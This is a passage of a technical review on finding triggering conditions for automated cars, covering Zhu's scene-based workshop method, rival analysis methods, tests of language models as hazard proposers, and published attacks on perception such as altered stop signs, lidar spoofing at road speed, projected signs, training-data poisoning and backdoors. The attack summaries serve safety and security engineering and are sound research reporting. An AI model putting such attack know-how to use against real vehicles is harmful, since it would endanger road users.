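Zhu demonstrates the procedure on a road with one lane in each direction. The car is passing a cyclist who has paused at the edge of its lane. Oncoming traffic is on the left, and another vehicle is behind. The plan is for the car to stay in its lane and keep its speed.

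The guide words produce several unintended manoeuvres. A lane change to the right is impossible because there is no lane there, and speeding up or slowing down is harmless because the cyclist is far enough to the side. Three hazardous manoeuvres remain: drifting out of the lane, changing lanes to the left, and stopping with a vehicle close behind. The table shows some conditions that could make the car stop.

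| Element | Stage | Condition | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Reception | Steep slope | Radar echoes take several paths and produce objects that do not exist |
| Road | Processing | Slope missing from the map | Objects appear to float and get the wrong position |
| Cyclist | Reception | Clothing that barely stands out from the background | Camera detects him too late |
| Cyclist | Processing | Touching a bike rack | Software fails to separate the two and reports something lying across the lane |
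| Cyclist | Planning | Hand gestures | Software expects him to ride back into the lane |

A team working from the physics of light would probably find the low-contrast clothing. The bike rack is harder to find that way, because the image can be sharp and the error occurs when the network decides where one object ends and the next begins. With the hand gestures, the perception network may have detected the cyclist correctly, and the error arises when other software predicts what he will do.

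Zhu writes that experts "confirm" a condition when the relevant feature is already in the scene, and "assume" it when they have altered the scene to include it. In both cases, the experts judge how the condition would affect the car's behaviour rather than observing it.

### Four workshops and 122 conditions

Zhu tried the method in four workshops in the summer of 2022, each planned to last two and a half hours. The 16 participants were developers or testers of automated driving functions. She chose ten scenes from 192 minutes of video recorded from a human-driven car in Hamburg. Each scene had to contain at least one object interacting with the car, and the car had to do at least two different things. These criteria favour busy scenes, which suit a search for new conditions but are not a representative sample of driving.

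The workshops produced 122 conditions, which Zhu sorted into eight clusters: ambiguous traffic guidance, the behaviour of road users, the features or state of objects, the condition of the road, fixed roadside structures, radio connections, the atmosphere, and occlusion. The conditions include fog and glare, but also a trailer with a photograph of a person on the back, a recumbent bicycle, and a roadside barrier whose striped shadow looks like lane markings.

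Only 15 of the 122 conditions, about 12 per cent, came up in more than one scene. Zhu takes this as a sign that the method finds conditions specific to each scene. It also suggests that an eleventh scene would probably have added more conditions. The clusters did recur from scene to scene, so the experts may have found most of the broad kinds of difficulty while missing many examples of each.

The low overlap has other possible explanations. No two workshops analysed the same scene, so the effect of the scene cannot be separated from the effect of the group of experts. The method also changed. In the first three workshops, a moderator had modelled the scenes in advance, and only the fourth group, which analysed a single scene, used the finished method with its detailed matrix.

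The number of entries also depends on how they are worded. The catalogue has separate entries for faded lane markings, faded solid lane markings and faded markings on a turning lane, as well as for light and heavy rain. If Zhu had merged such entries, the total would be lower and more of them might be shared. She used a fixed sentence pattern and vocabulary to limit this problem, but still had to look for duplicates by hand. For example, "Lying beacon on road" and "beacon lies on road" describe the same thing but fit two different patterns.

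Most of the 122 conditions are linked to sensing, far fewer to planning and fewest to action. This does not prove that sensing is the weakest part of an automated car, because Zhu recommends recording only the first function in the chain that goes wrong, which shifts doubtful cases towards sensing. For example, if a car brakes hard for a plastic bag it failed to recognise, the error is recorded under sensing, even though the car might have steered around the bag with better planning. Zhu also suggests that sensing errors make it harder for experts to identify separate problems further down the chain.

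A small experiment in the fourth workshop raises doubts about how much the scenes help. The experts first analysed their only scene, which yielded 20 conditions. They then filled in the matrix without a scene, for which Zhu had planned only 20 minutes, and came up with 43 conditions. The comparison is unfair because the group had to learn the method during the first part and had practised by the second. It is also unclear from the totals how many of the 43 were new or would matter on a real road. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a scene makes experts more productive. If scenes help, it must be by leading experts to conditions they would otherwise overlook. Testing that would require two comparable groups and an entry-by-entry comparison of their lists.

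### Effort, and knowing when to stop

The experts found the procedure systematic and easy to repeat, and one praised it for drawing attention to the behaviour of road users. But one called it very complicated for a simple situation, and another doubted that it was efficient, because many scenes share conditions that a team has to re-evaluate each time.

For the first phase of the cyclist scene, Zhu lists 11 relevant elements, which combine with five stages and three hazardous manoeuvres to give 165 cells. At one minute per cell, this phase alone would take longer than a whole workshop, and the scene has two more phases. Zhu replies that some repetition is unavoidable and that software could take over part of the preparation, such as recognising manoeuvres in recorded data. She adds that a condition that comes up repeatedly is probably common on the road and could be tested first.

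One expert raised a complaint that is harder to answer, that it is "sometimes difficult to decide when we are 'done' with a scenario". A team can reach analysis completeness by working through every cell of the matrix without exhausting the possibilities in any of them. The rules allow it to vary the details of each element, and there is no end to the clothes a cyclist might wear or the things he might carry.

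Zhu accepts that nobody can prove that SHFA has found every difficult condition in an open world. She proposes aiming for sufficiency instead, and estimating it from how much of the operational design domain the analysed scenes cover. A team could then at least notice that its scenes include no tunnels or roundabouts. But coverage measures only which elements the team has analysed, not how thoroughly. One scene with a cyclist would cover the element "cyclist" whether the team found five conditions there or fifty.

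### What other methods need and find

Fault trees and failure-mode tables are more familiar to safety engineers, but Zhu excludes both because they organise conditions that somebody already knows. ISO 21448 gives an example of a cause tree, similar to a fault tree, in which software mistakes a low branch over the road for an obstacle and the car brakes suddenly. The tree helps engineers work out which combinations of causes are enough to produce the hazard, but somebody has to think of the branch before it can be included.

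In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) use a table in the failure-mode style to analyse the emergency brake of a test robot with four lidars. They took their conditions from a database based on ISO 21448 and a British classification of driving environments. For each condition, the table adds the cause, the consequence, the severity, how often the situation arises and a possible remedy. They define heavy snow as visibility below 500 metres with more than 5 millimetres of precipitation an hour, and note that it may shorten the lidar's range too much for the robot to stop in time.

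The team's figures can make this more precise. They calculate the safe distance to a stationary object as

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

where v is the speed, ρ the reaction time, a the greatest acceleration during that time, and b the braking deceleration. At 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s², the three terms come to about 13.9, 1 and 25.2 metres. The robot therefore needs about 40 metres, and snow becomes dangerous once it cuts the lidar's range below that. This is a claim that engineers can test, which the word "snow" alone is not. But snow was already in the database when the team began.

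*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) can lead to new conditions, and Zhu notes that ISO 21448 recommends it for this purpose. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. They look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, such as a missing brake command while a pedestrian is crossing, then devise *loss scenarios* that explain how this could happen, such as low sun hiding the pedestrian. Zhu objects that the method gives little help with this last step. A car can fail to brake in countless scenes, and experts who only brainstorm may come up with a few similar ones. She suggests adding her matrix at this point. *AV-SLAF*, by Lyu, Kou and colleagues, addresses the same weakness by building layered scenes into the control diagram and combining STPA with cause trees.

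Zhu also compares SHFA with a method by Kramer and colleagues, designed to identify hazardous scenarios and estimate their risk. That method starts from a model of the vehicle's functions, uses guide words to find hazards and functional insufficiencies, and then traces causes out into the environment with a fault tree. Analysts need to know how the system works inside, and a model of its functions often doesn't exist early in development. SHFA can do without such a model, but several of Zhu's experts struggled with her generic model of the driving functions and asked for more concrete information.

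In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues at Tongji University (2022) tried to make the search for triggering conditions less dependent on inspiration. They used *ontologies*, formal descriptions of kinds of things and the relations between them, which analysts can use to generate combinations systematically. One ontology covers what can disrupt perception, and the other covers the stages of perception. The sources of disruption fall into three groups: things the car must recognise, such as other road users; things it should ignore because it cannot meaningfully collide with them; and changes to the whole environment, such as darkness. The stages are generating a signal, turning it into data, extracting features and identifying the object.

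Each condition consists of a source, the stage it affects and the effect. For example, Xing and colleagues describe a 2016 Tesla crash. The source was a lorry's white trailer against a bright sky, the affected stage was feature extraction, and the effect was that the camera system failed to recognise the trailer.

This scheme includes errors that occur even when the sensor data is good, which many of the physics-based lists leave out, but its treatment of them is shallow. Xing and colleagues consider a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical, so they reason from general features such as texture, colour and shape. This approach would not reveal gaps in a network's training data.

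One team identified 87 conditions for a self-driving street sweeper and tested 20 of them in the field, where eight caused risky behaviour. The method therefore finds conditions that matter, at least for this vehicle. The result is weak evidence about the other 67 conditions unless the team chose the 20 at random.

| Method | What analysts need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or cause tree | A hazard and known causes | Combinations of causes that produce the hazard |
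| Failure-mode table | The system's parts and a list of conditions | Consequences and remedies for each condition |
| STPA | A diagram of controllers and commands | Unsafe commands and possible explanations |
| Kramer and colleagues | A model of the vehicle's functions | Hazardous scenarios with chains of causes |
| Ontology | A classification of surroundings and perception stages | Combinations of source, stage and effect |
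| SHFA | Driving scenes and experts | Conditions tied to a scene, a function and a manoeuvre |

Most of this comparison rests on theoretical arguments by Zhu, who designed one of the competing methods and did not have separate teams apply the methods to the same scenes. The field has not agreed on a best method. Wan (2025), in the TU Munich master's thesis *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, built another ontology-based tool, reasoning that no mature method for identifying triggering conditions existed.

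### Language models as proposers

All these methods require people to fill many cells with plausible text. Language models can do that in minutes, but the results are hard to judge. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a test on an aircraft's automatic brakes in which people rated 39 of 50 unsafe commands and 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful. The raters seem to have been generous, because the scenarios included a wing that breaks and an autopilot that fails in mid-flight, neither of which has much to do with wheel brakes.

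Other evaluations were less favourable. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one in which 64 per cent of a model's answers contained useful information, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands. In a test of four models on HAZOP, 19 to 37 per cent of the proposed scenarios were valid. These studies used different tasks and models, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They also don't measure how many conditions nobody proposed, and those omissions are the most serious weakness in a catalogue.

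In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison with human work described here. They collected 3,000 hazard analyses that certified safety engineers had produced for industrial projects. All of them concern unintended acceleration, in different driving situations. The researchers gave the situations to nine language models, which had to complete the analyses. Another model then graded how well the answers matched the engineers' on a scale from 0 to 1. Its grades agreed closely with those of human experts in a check of 180 answers.

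With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models scored at least 0.95 at naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the situation leads to harm was 0.2. The answers often left out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and the surrounding traffic, which are the sort of details a threat catalogue consists of. The models were also unreliable at rating risk. They wrongly classed 15 per cent of the cases that needed special safety requirements as needing none, and this rose to 41 per cent when they had to write out their reasoning first.

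The models may be better at describing the path to harm than their low score suggests. In one published example of an incomplete answer, the engineers' version mentions a downhill road that does not appear in the scene description printed with it. The grading also uses the engineers' text as the answer key, so a model gets no credit for a valid danger that the engineers missed. The models included GPT-5.5, and newer ones may do better. More importantly, the task was to analyse a known malfunction under ISO 26262, which is a different skill from finding unknown triggering conditions.

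Testing proposed scenes in a simulator is one way around the problem of grading them. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use one language model to propose scenes and a second to criticise them, then run the improved scenes in simulation. If a scene causes trouble, the first model proposes similar ones, and otherwise it tries something new. The team then groups the results to find which conditions expose a weakness. They report that this found more hazards than other automatic ways of generating scenes. However, a simulator can only reveal the effects of conditions it reproduces, so one without realistic glare would never show that low sun matters. The scenes are also much simpler than a street full of people, since they consist of obstacles, waypoints and goals.

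None of these studies compared the triggering conditions that a team of engineers and a language model found in the same street scenes. Such a test would be worth running, because a model could be useful by finding some conditions that the engineers miss, even if it did worse than them overall.

How much a model adds may depend on when people see its answers. Siddique argues that engineers who read a model's analysis first tend to think in its categories and spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing conditions. They may also doubt their own ideas when the model has not listed them. Suppose a scene holds 100 conditions, of which a team would find 60 and a model 40. If they work separately and their finds are independent, together they find 76. If reading the model's list first halves the team's chance of finding each condition, from 60 to 30 per cent, the combined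 list has 58 conditions, fewer than the team would have found alone.

The halving is an invented figure, and Siddique's theory draws on research into how people use automated advice, not on experiments with safety teams. Still, a team can easily take the precaution it suggests by filling in its own matrix before opening the model's version, then merging the two. The team should keep both originals, because the merged list no longer shows which conditions people and model found independently.

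## Entries for deliberate attacks

Low sun shines into westbound cameras on a fairly predictable number of evenings a year, so an engineer can estimate how often a car will encounter it. Nobody can estimate how often a car will encounter printed patterns taped to stop signs, because a city might see none for ten years and then forty in a week after a prank becomes popular.

Security engineers therefore build an entry from different parts: an attacker, an *asset* to protect, a means of compromising it, and an expected outcome. Instead of a frequency, they give the attack a *feasibility* rating based on how hard it would be to carry out. For the stop sign, the attacker is any passer-by with a printer, the asset is the car's list of detected signs, the means is the pattern, and the outcome is a stop sign missing from the list. The attack is fairly feasible because the attacker has to reach the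 sign but needs no access to the car. The rating does not measure whether anyone would want to carry out the attack.

### Safety and security in one workflow

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combined the safety procedure (HARA) and the security procedure (TARA) so that a team can run both side by side on the same perception network. They assume a car that can drive without constant supervision and has separate modules for sensing, perception, planning and control. They consider only cameras.

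| Step | Safety side (HARA) | Security side (TARA) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the perception module, its inputs and its outputs | Use the same description |
| 2 | Ask how each weakness of the network could make the module malfunction | List the assets and the protection each one needs |
| 3 | Identify hazards | Write threat scenarios |
| 4–5 | Rate severity, exposure and controllability | Rate impact and feasibility |
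| 6 | Set safety goals | Decide how to treat each risk |

*Exposure* is how often the dangerous situation arises, and only the safety side has a column for this frequency. *Controllability* is how well the people involved could still prevent harm.

The team defined six assets and kept three: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network, and the network's outputs. It set aside the computer that runs the network, the stored calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updates, because the network's limitations do not affect them directly. Omitting the pipeline is odd, because the only threat scenario to which the team gave a high feasibility rating has an attacker slipping manipulated images into the training data. Pavlitska and her colleagues file that scenario under the network's behaviour, but a carmaker that copied the three assets could easily forget to protect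 its training data.

The analysis covers five limitations of neural networks, taken from an earlier list by Sämann and colleagues.

| Limitation | What it means | Result on the safety side | Example of a threat scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network errs on inputs unlike its training data | Collision with an object it failed to detect | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car |
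| Efficiency | The network needs a lot of computing power | Car brakes or steers too late | Flickering lights slow perception down |
| Explainability | Engineers cannot follow how it reaches an output | Weaknesses stay hidden during operation | Someone causes errors that nobody can trace |
| Plausibility | It is confident of impossible things, such as a floating pedestrian | Wrong manoeuvre because of a false obstacle | Someone inserts objects with unrealistic shapes |
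| Robustness | Small changes to the input change the output | Crash or missed detection | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road |

In ISO's terms, these limitations are functional insufficiencies, so they fit better under ISO 21448 than under ISO 26262, whose procedure Pavlitska and her colleagues use. The explainability row also contains no hazard in the ISO sense, because hidden weaknesses are not vehicle behaviour.

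### Where the ratings agree and diverge

Limitations in generalisation and robustness are rated as serious for both safety and security. A network that cannot handle unfamiliar objects may miss a sofa that fell off a lorry, or a strange object that somebody left on the road to cause a crash. Every security scenario for these two limitations is rated as high risk.

The two columns agree on robustness partly because of the wording. The safety hazard is a misclassification "from crafted adversarial inputs", so both columns describe an attack. A safety analysis that started from a natural cause, such as a few raindrops on the lens, might have produced a different rating.

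For efficiency, the security risk is medium for rapidly changing scenes and low for delays in passing on the output. The team would accept the low risk and monitor it. On the safety side, a late detection gets the worst controllability class because the driver has no time to take over.

The safety and security assessments differ most on plausibility. Pavlitska and colleagues consider the safety impact of implausible outputs relatively low, partly because a driver might regain control after a false obstacle. They see a higher security risk because an attacker could use impossible objects to mislead the car without triggering its safety responses. But their table gives this attack low feasibility on the grounds that monitoring would detect it. These assessments can't both hold for the same car, because the attack is hard if the car checks whether outputs are physically possible, and false obstacles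 are a bigger safety problem if it doesn't.

The feasibility column contains another mistake that other teams could easily repeat. The attack with an unfamiliar object gets a medium rating because such inputs are rare. Rarity is a good reason for a low exposure rating on the safety side, but an attacker can bring the object himself. Feasibility should depend on how easily he can find out which objects the network misses. The rating for the sticker on a vehicle is better justified, because the attacker has to get close.

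The three authors assigned all the ratings themselves, without incident data or a panel of experts, and they name this as the main limitation. Their tables are most useful as a worked example of the procedure, since they do not measure which threats matter most.

### What the UN's list leaves out

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it. The version on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, requires manufacturers to consider every threat listed in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". Most of the annex concerns servers, communication channels, software updates, ports and stored data.

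Three entries come close to covering attacks that deceive perception from outside the vehicle. Entry 4.1 covers forged messages, including satellite positioning signals. Entry 16.3 covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, which could include a laser aimed at a lidar. Entry 32.1 covers manipulation of what a sensor measures and gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The annex has no entry for an altered road sign, a projected image or an object designed to confuse a perception network.

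The prescribed remedies fit such attacks badly. To guard against forged messages, the vehicle must verify that each message is authentic, but a stop sign has no digital signature to check. Entry 16.3 prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, and entry 32.1 prescribes preventing unauthorised access, but an attacker who aims a laser at a sensor from the roadside doesn't need access to any system. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that such spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) is hard to notice because the false signal arrives through the sensor's normal physical channel and doesn't disturb the digital processing behind it. The annex does include a more promising remedy, comparing data from different sources, but lists it under an entry about people who tamper with data to evade monitoring.

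The World Forum that maintains the regulation revised the annex's spoofing examples in June 2023, by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). The discussion beforehand was about spoofed messages or data received by the vehicle, the subject of a proposal from SAE International that January, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs. SAE's expert worried that the annex might be read as restricting how manufacturers design their defences.

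A carmaker could therefore work through every line of Annex 5, achieve analysis completeness, and still have no entry for the taped stop sign. To cover that attack, it would have to rely on someone remembering the clause about other relevant risks. The threat list from the French research project PRISSMA is a better starting point because it has separate chapters for communications, outward-facing sensors and machine learning.

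### Classes by channel, knowledge and access

A catalogue can sort attacks by the channel through which they reach the network. Four channels cover the attacks described here.

| Channel | What the attacker changes | Typical outcome | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A sign or another object | Real sign missing, or false sign reported | To the roadside or the object |
| Projected light | What the camera sees on a surface | Sign reported that does not exist | Within sight of the road |
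| Sensor signals | Light, sound or radio waves reaching the sensor | Objects missing, invented or in the wrong place | Near the vehicle, or up to about 100 metres away |
| Training data | Images from which the network learns | Errors in particular situations chosen in advance | To the data, long before the drive |

The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an early example of the second channel, in which a projector made a vehicle accept false traffic signs as real. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) divides the third channel into jamming, which makes a sensor's data worse or unusable, and spoofing, which makes the data false. The difference matters for detection because a jammed camera may produce an obviously useless picture, while a spoofed lidar can produce a clean point cloud containing a wall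 that isn't there.

The fourth channel needs its own entries because the attack and the error can be years apart. Nobody who inspects the road or the sensors will find anything wrong. Cao and colleagues also discuss *backdoors*, a related threat in which a network behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

A second way to sort attacks is by what the attacker knows. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call an attack *white-box* if the attacker knows the network's internals and *black-box* if not. Black-box attacks come in three kinds. In a *transfer* attack, the attacker develops the attack on another network and relies on the target making the same mistake. In a *score-based* attack, the attacker can see the confidence scores for the target's answers, and in a *decision-based* attack, only the answers. In a *grey-box* attack,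 the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the timing of a lidar's pulses but not its software.

A team should record the knowledge an attack requires, because this can change even when the car doesn't. If a supplier's perception network leaks, anyone who downloads it can develop attacks that previously only an insider could have developed. Earlier feasibility ratings for those attacks would then be wrong.

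Yan and Yin also distinguish *targeted* attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer, from *untargeted* attacks, which aim for any wrong answer. Making a network misread a speed limit sign as any other sign is easier than making it read 30 as 80, and the two kinds of error create different hazards.

According to Cao and colleagues, an attack on a real road must withstand changing weather and light, a wide range of distances and angles as the car moves, and the combination of data from several sensors. An attack that has worked only on a single stored photograph has not been tested under any of these conditions.

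### Altered signs and cars on sale

Researchers have claimed successful attacks on commercial cars since 2019, when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first such result, under real driving conditions. But an attack that works on one system may not work on another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reported the first large comparison.

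They borrowed or rented four cars of different makes from model years 2023 and 2024. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise American 25 mph signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a network and developed each on two publicly available networks. They drove each of the resulting 30 combinations three times.

The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car, which still read the altered speed limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original researchers transferred their attacks between academic networks.

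The average does not show how hard it is to predict from published success rates which attack will work. One of the two successful methods had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9 per cent. The method with the highest, 89.8 per cent, failed against all four cars, although its original publication had demonstrated it on a commercial vehicle.

Part of the explanation lies outside the perception network. Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of each car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Such cars keep a recognition result until they have passed the sign's position.

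This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time has to work at all ten moments, which happens in only 35 per cent of approaches (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign that fools the network 10 per cent of the time has to work only once, which happens in 65 per cent of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Successive video frames are not independent, so the real figures will differ, but memory still makes hiding harder and faking easier. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of some earlier hiding attacks with memory included, success rates fell from roughly 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even for attackers who knew the network.

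The road tests covered only hiding attacks, so they are not evidence that these cars resist fake signs. The team drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one test out of eight. The team estimates that its results represent at least a third of the American market, but it counted every car sold by five brands and tested one model from each of four.

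### From a wrong output to a dangerous manoeuvre

The memory for signs is one of many mechanisms that can affect whether a perception error changes how the car moves. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 publications on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how far each resulting error could spread. They started from the premise that an attack can succeed against a component without causing harm at the level of the vehicle.

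Each attack has a graph that runs from the attacker's action, through errors in detection, tracking, prediction and planning, to an event such as hard braking. Each link in the graph has a condition. For example, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames counts as intermittent, which is too weak to disturb prediction directly. But a tracker, the software that follows an object from frame to frame, can fill the gaps and turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. Two experts drew each graph independently and then reconciled their versions.

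One of their examples is a false vehicle created by lidar spoofing. If the false vehicle is stationary, it has to appear very near the car to make it brake hard, and modern sensors make spoofing anything within 5 metres difficult. If it moves, it can appear much further away. The tracker follows it, the prediction software forecasts that it will cross the car's path, and the car brakes to avoid the predicted collision. An analyst who rated only the stationary case would underestimate the attack's feasibility.

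A catalogue entry for an attack needs a field stating how long the error must last and how close to the car it must appear, because the same false detection in a single frame may stop one car and be harmless in another. Entries for natural threats can often omit this field.

### Lidar spoofing at road speed

Before 2025, researchers had tested lidar spoofing mostly on stationary sensors or vehicles moving at walking pace. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues at the same NDSS conference, reported tests on a car moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, starting from about 110 metres away.

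A person drove the car along a private road towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane, while the team used roadside equipment to try to remove him from the lidar data. Without the attack, the detector found him in every frame between 10 and 40 metres. Under attack, it missed him in at least 96 per cent of cases at all six speeds until the car was 20 metres away. The team gives 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 kilometres an hour. One second of reaction time would increase the stopping distance to about 37 metres, so the car would not be able to stop in time after the pedestrian reappeared.

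The results are harder to interpret for a second lidar, which uses *pulse fingerprinting* to tell its own echoes from those of other lidars. With the car driving at 60 kilometres an hour, a new version of the attack, which requires partial knowledge of the sensor's timing, hid the pedestrian completely until the car was 40 metres away. Between 20 and 30 metres, it succeeded in half the cases. But at that distance the detector found him only 49 per cent of the time without any attack, so the attack added nothing there if every missed detection counts as a success.

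Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle hit an inflatable car that it had stopped 7 metres short of when it was not under attack. In another test, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The testing road limited the wall test to 15 kilometres an hour, and the team ran the crash test at 5 kilometres an hour to avoid damaging the facilities, so neither test shows a self-driving vehicle crashing at road speed.

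The vehicle in the crash test detected objects with a hand-written method that groups nearby lidar points and uses no neural network. The result is therefore about the sensor, and if the points belonging to a car are missing, retraining a perception network will not restore them.

The tests took place on a straight, flat road, and the equipment tracked a single lidar. Commercial robotaxis combine several sensors and may have other defences. Sato and colleagues doubt that extra sensors would be enough, since an attacker could use several devices and researchers have also found weaknesses in cameras and radar. The equipment is expensive, and a person who wants to cause a crash could throw a rock instead, but the team replies that attacking the technology itself might appeal to someone who wants to ruin the reputation of driverless services.

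Many vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves, by matching their surroundings against a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports attacks on this function with real ground vehicles, which shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, for all three algorithms tested. A car with such an error can steer off the road even if it detects every object correctly, so a catalogue organised around missing and invented objects would have no place for this attack.

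### Networks that drive end to end

Zhang and colleagues limit their survey to vehicles with separate modules. In an *end-to-end* system, a jointly trained model turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands, and there may be no list of detected objects for an engineer to inspect. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator.

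They simulated three attacks, all on the cameras. One blurred the image, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes, as electromagnetic interference can. The third made small digital changes to create ghost objects. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

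Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser scored 74. Blurring every frame cut their scores to 0.1 and 1.5. Blurring just one frame in eleven, about two a second, cut Transfuser's score to 36.

The other results are erratic. Severe stripes in every frame stopped Transfuser almost at once, but the same stripes did no harm in every fourth frame and cut the score to 22 in every eleventh. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine tests with stripes, which is higher than its score without an attack, because it normally drives so cautiously that it runs out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a stripe happens to cover something important. The tests used a single route of 1,130 metres, so chance could explain much of the pattern. Even so, a team cannot assume that a network that withstands the strongest version of an attack will withstand a weaker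 one.

Interfuser's scores generally fell less than Transfuser's, which the researchers attribute to Interfuser's separate controller that enforces safety rules. Neither system is a vision-language model, a network that processes text as well as images, so the scores provide little evidence about cars that use such models to interpret a scene.

Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise the three attacks, and it classified every test image correctly. However, it had seen examples of all three during training, and they assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. A method trained only on normal images could partly separate the blurred images from normal ones, but not the images from the other two attacks. Like a catalogue, a detector trained on known attacks may offer little protection against attacks that nobody has included.

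### One list or two

In *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) mention difficult environments and deliberate attacks together as sources of threats. Putting both on the same list makes practical sense because many attacks have a natural counterpart with nearly the same effect.

| Effect | Natural cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Camera is dazzled | Low sun | Bright lamp aimed at the lens |
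| Image is blurred | Vibration on a rough road | Sound that disturbs the stabiliser |
| Lidar points are missing | Matt black car | Laser aimed at the sensor |
| Sign goes unrecognised | Snow on the sign | Printed pattern on the sign |
| Something is reported that does not exist | Reflection in a polished coach | Projected sign |

If an attack and a natural threat have the same effect, a team can test for both with the same equipment, and some remedies help with both. Manufacturers developed pulse fingerprinting to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from disturbing each other, and it also hinders attackers. A joint list also makes it less likely that the safety team and the security team will both overlook the taped stop sign. The vocabulary overlaps too. Yan and Yin's table of attack methods includes ImageNet-C, a widely used set of images with simulated fog, snow, blur and noise, which involves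 no attacker.

The argument for listing attacks separately is that attackers adapt to defences, while natural hazards such as fog do not. Sato and colleagues, for example, developed an attack to get around pulse fingerprinting. Yan and Yin describe the same pattern in research on defences, where *defensive distillation*, a way of training networks to resist small changes, proved weak once attackers took it into account. An entry for a natural hazard can therefore be closed when the tests are good enough, but an entry for an attack stays open for as long as people can look for a way around the defence.

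An attacker also chooses the place and the moment, and can wait for fog or glare or pick the junction where a missed stop sign is most dangerous. Estimates that rely on chance encounters therefore fail for deliberate attacks. Carmakers gain from sharing a list of weather conditions, but researchers can be more guarded about attacks. Wang and colleagues withheld the name of the vulnerable car, and Sato and colleagues warned manufacturers before publishing.

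For some attacks, a mathematical bound can take the place of a frequency. In *randomised smoothing*, one of the methods that Yan and Yin review, the network classifies many copies of an image with random noise added, and the most common answer wins. That answer is then guaranteed to stay the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice, engineers use a cautious estimate of the two probabilities. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including those nobody has thought of, which no list can do.

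The radius is small, however. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is about 0.64 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels of a grey image and changes each by 0.5 produces a change of size 25, about forty times the radius. The guarantee therefore does not cover this kind of attack, which anyone with a printer could carry out.

The arguments for a single list of natural and deliberate threats concern their effects on the data, while the arguments for separate lists concern their likelihood. A team can accommodate both by listing each effect once and recording its natural and deliberate causes separately, with an exposure rating for natural causes and a feasibility rating for deliberate ones. It should also keep the test results separate, because a network's ability to cope with blur from rough roads is weak evidence that it can cope with blur an attacker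 has timed to hide a pedestrian.

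## Experiments that test whether listed conditions matter

To check whether a listed condition matters, researchers run a program on images with and without the condition and compare how often the program misinterprets them. Zendel and colleagues did this for the stereo vision list they derived from CV-HAZOP.

### Errors inside the marked areas

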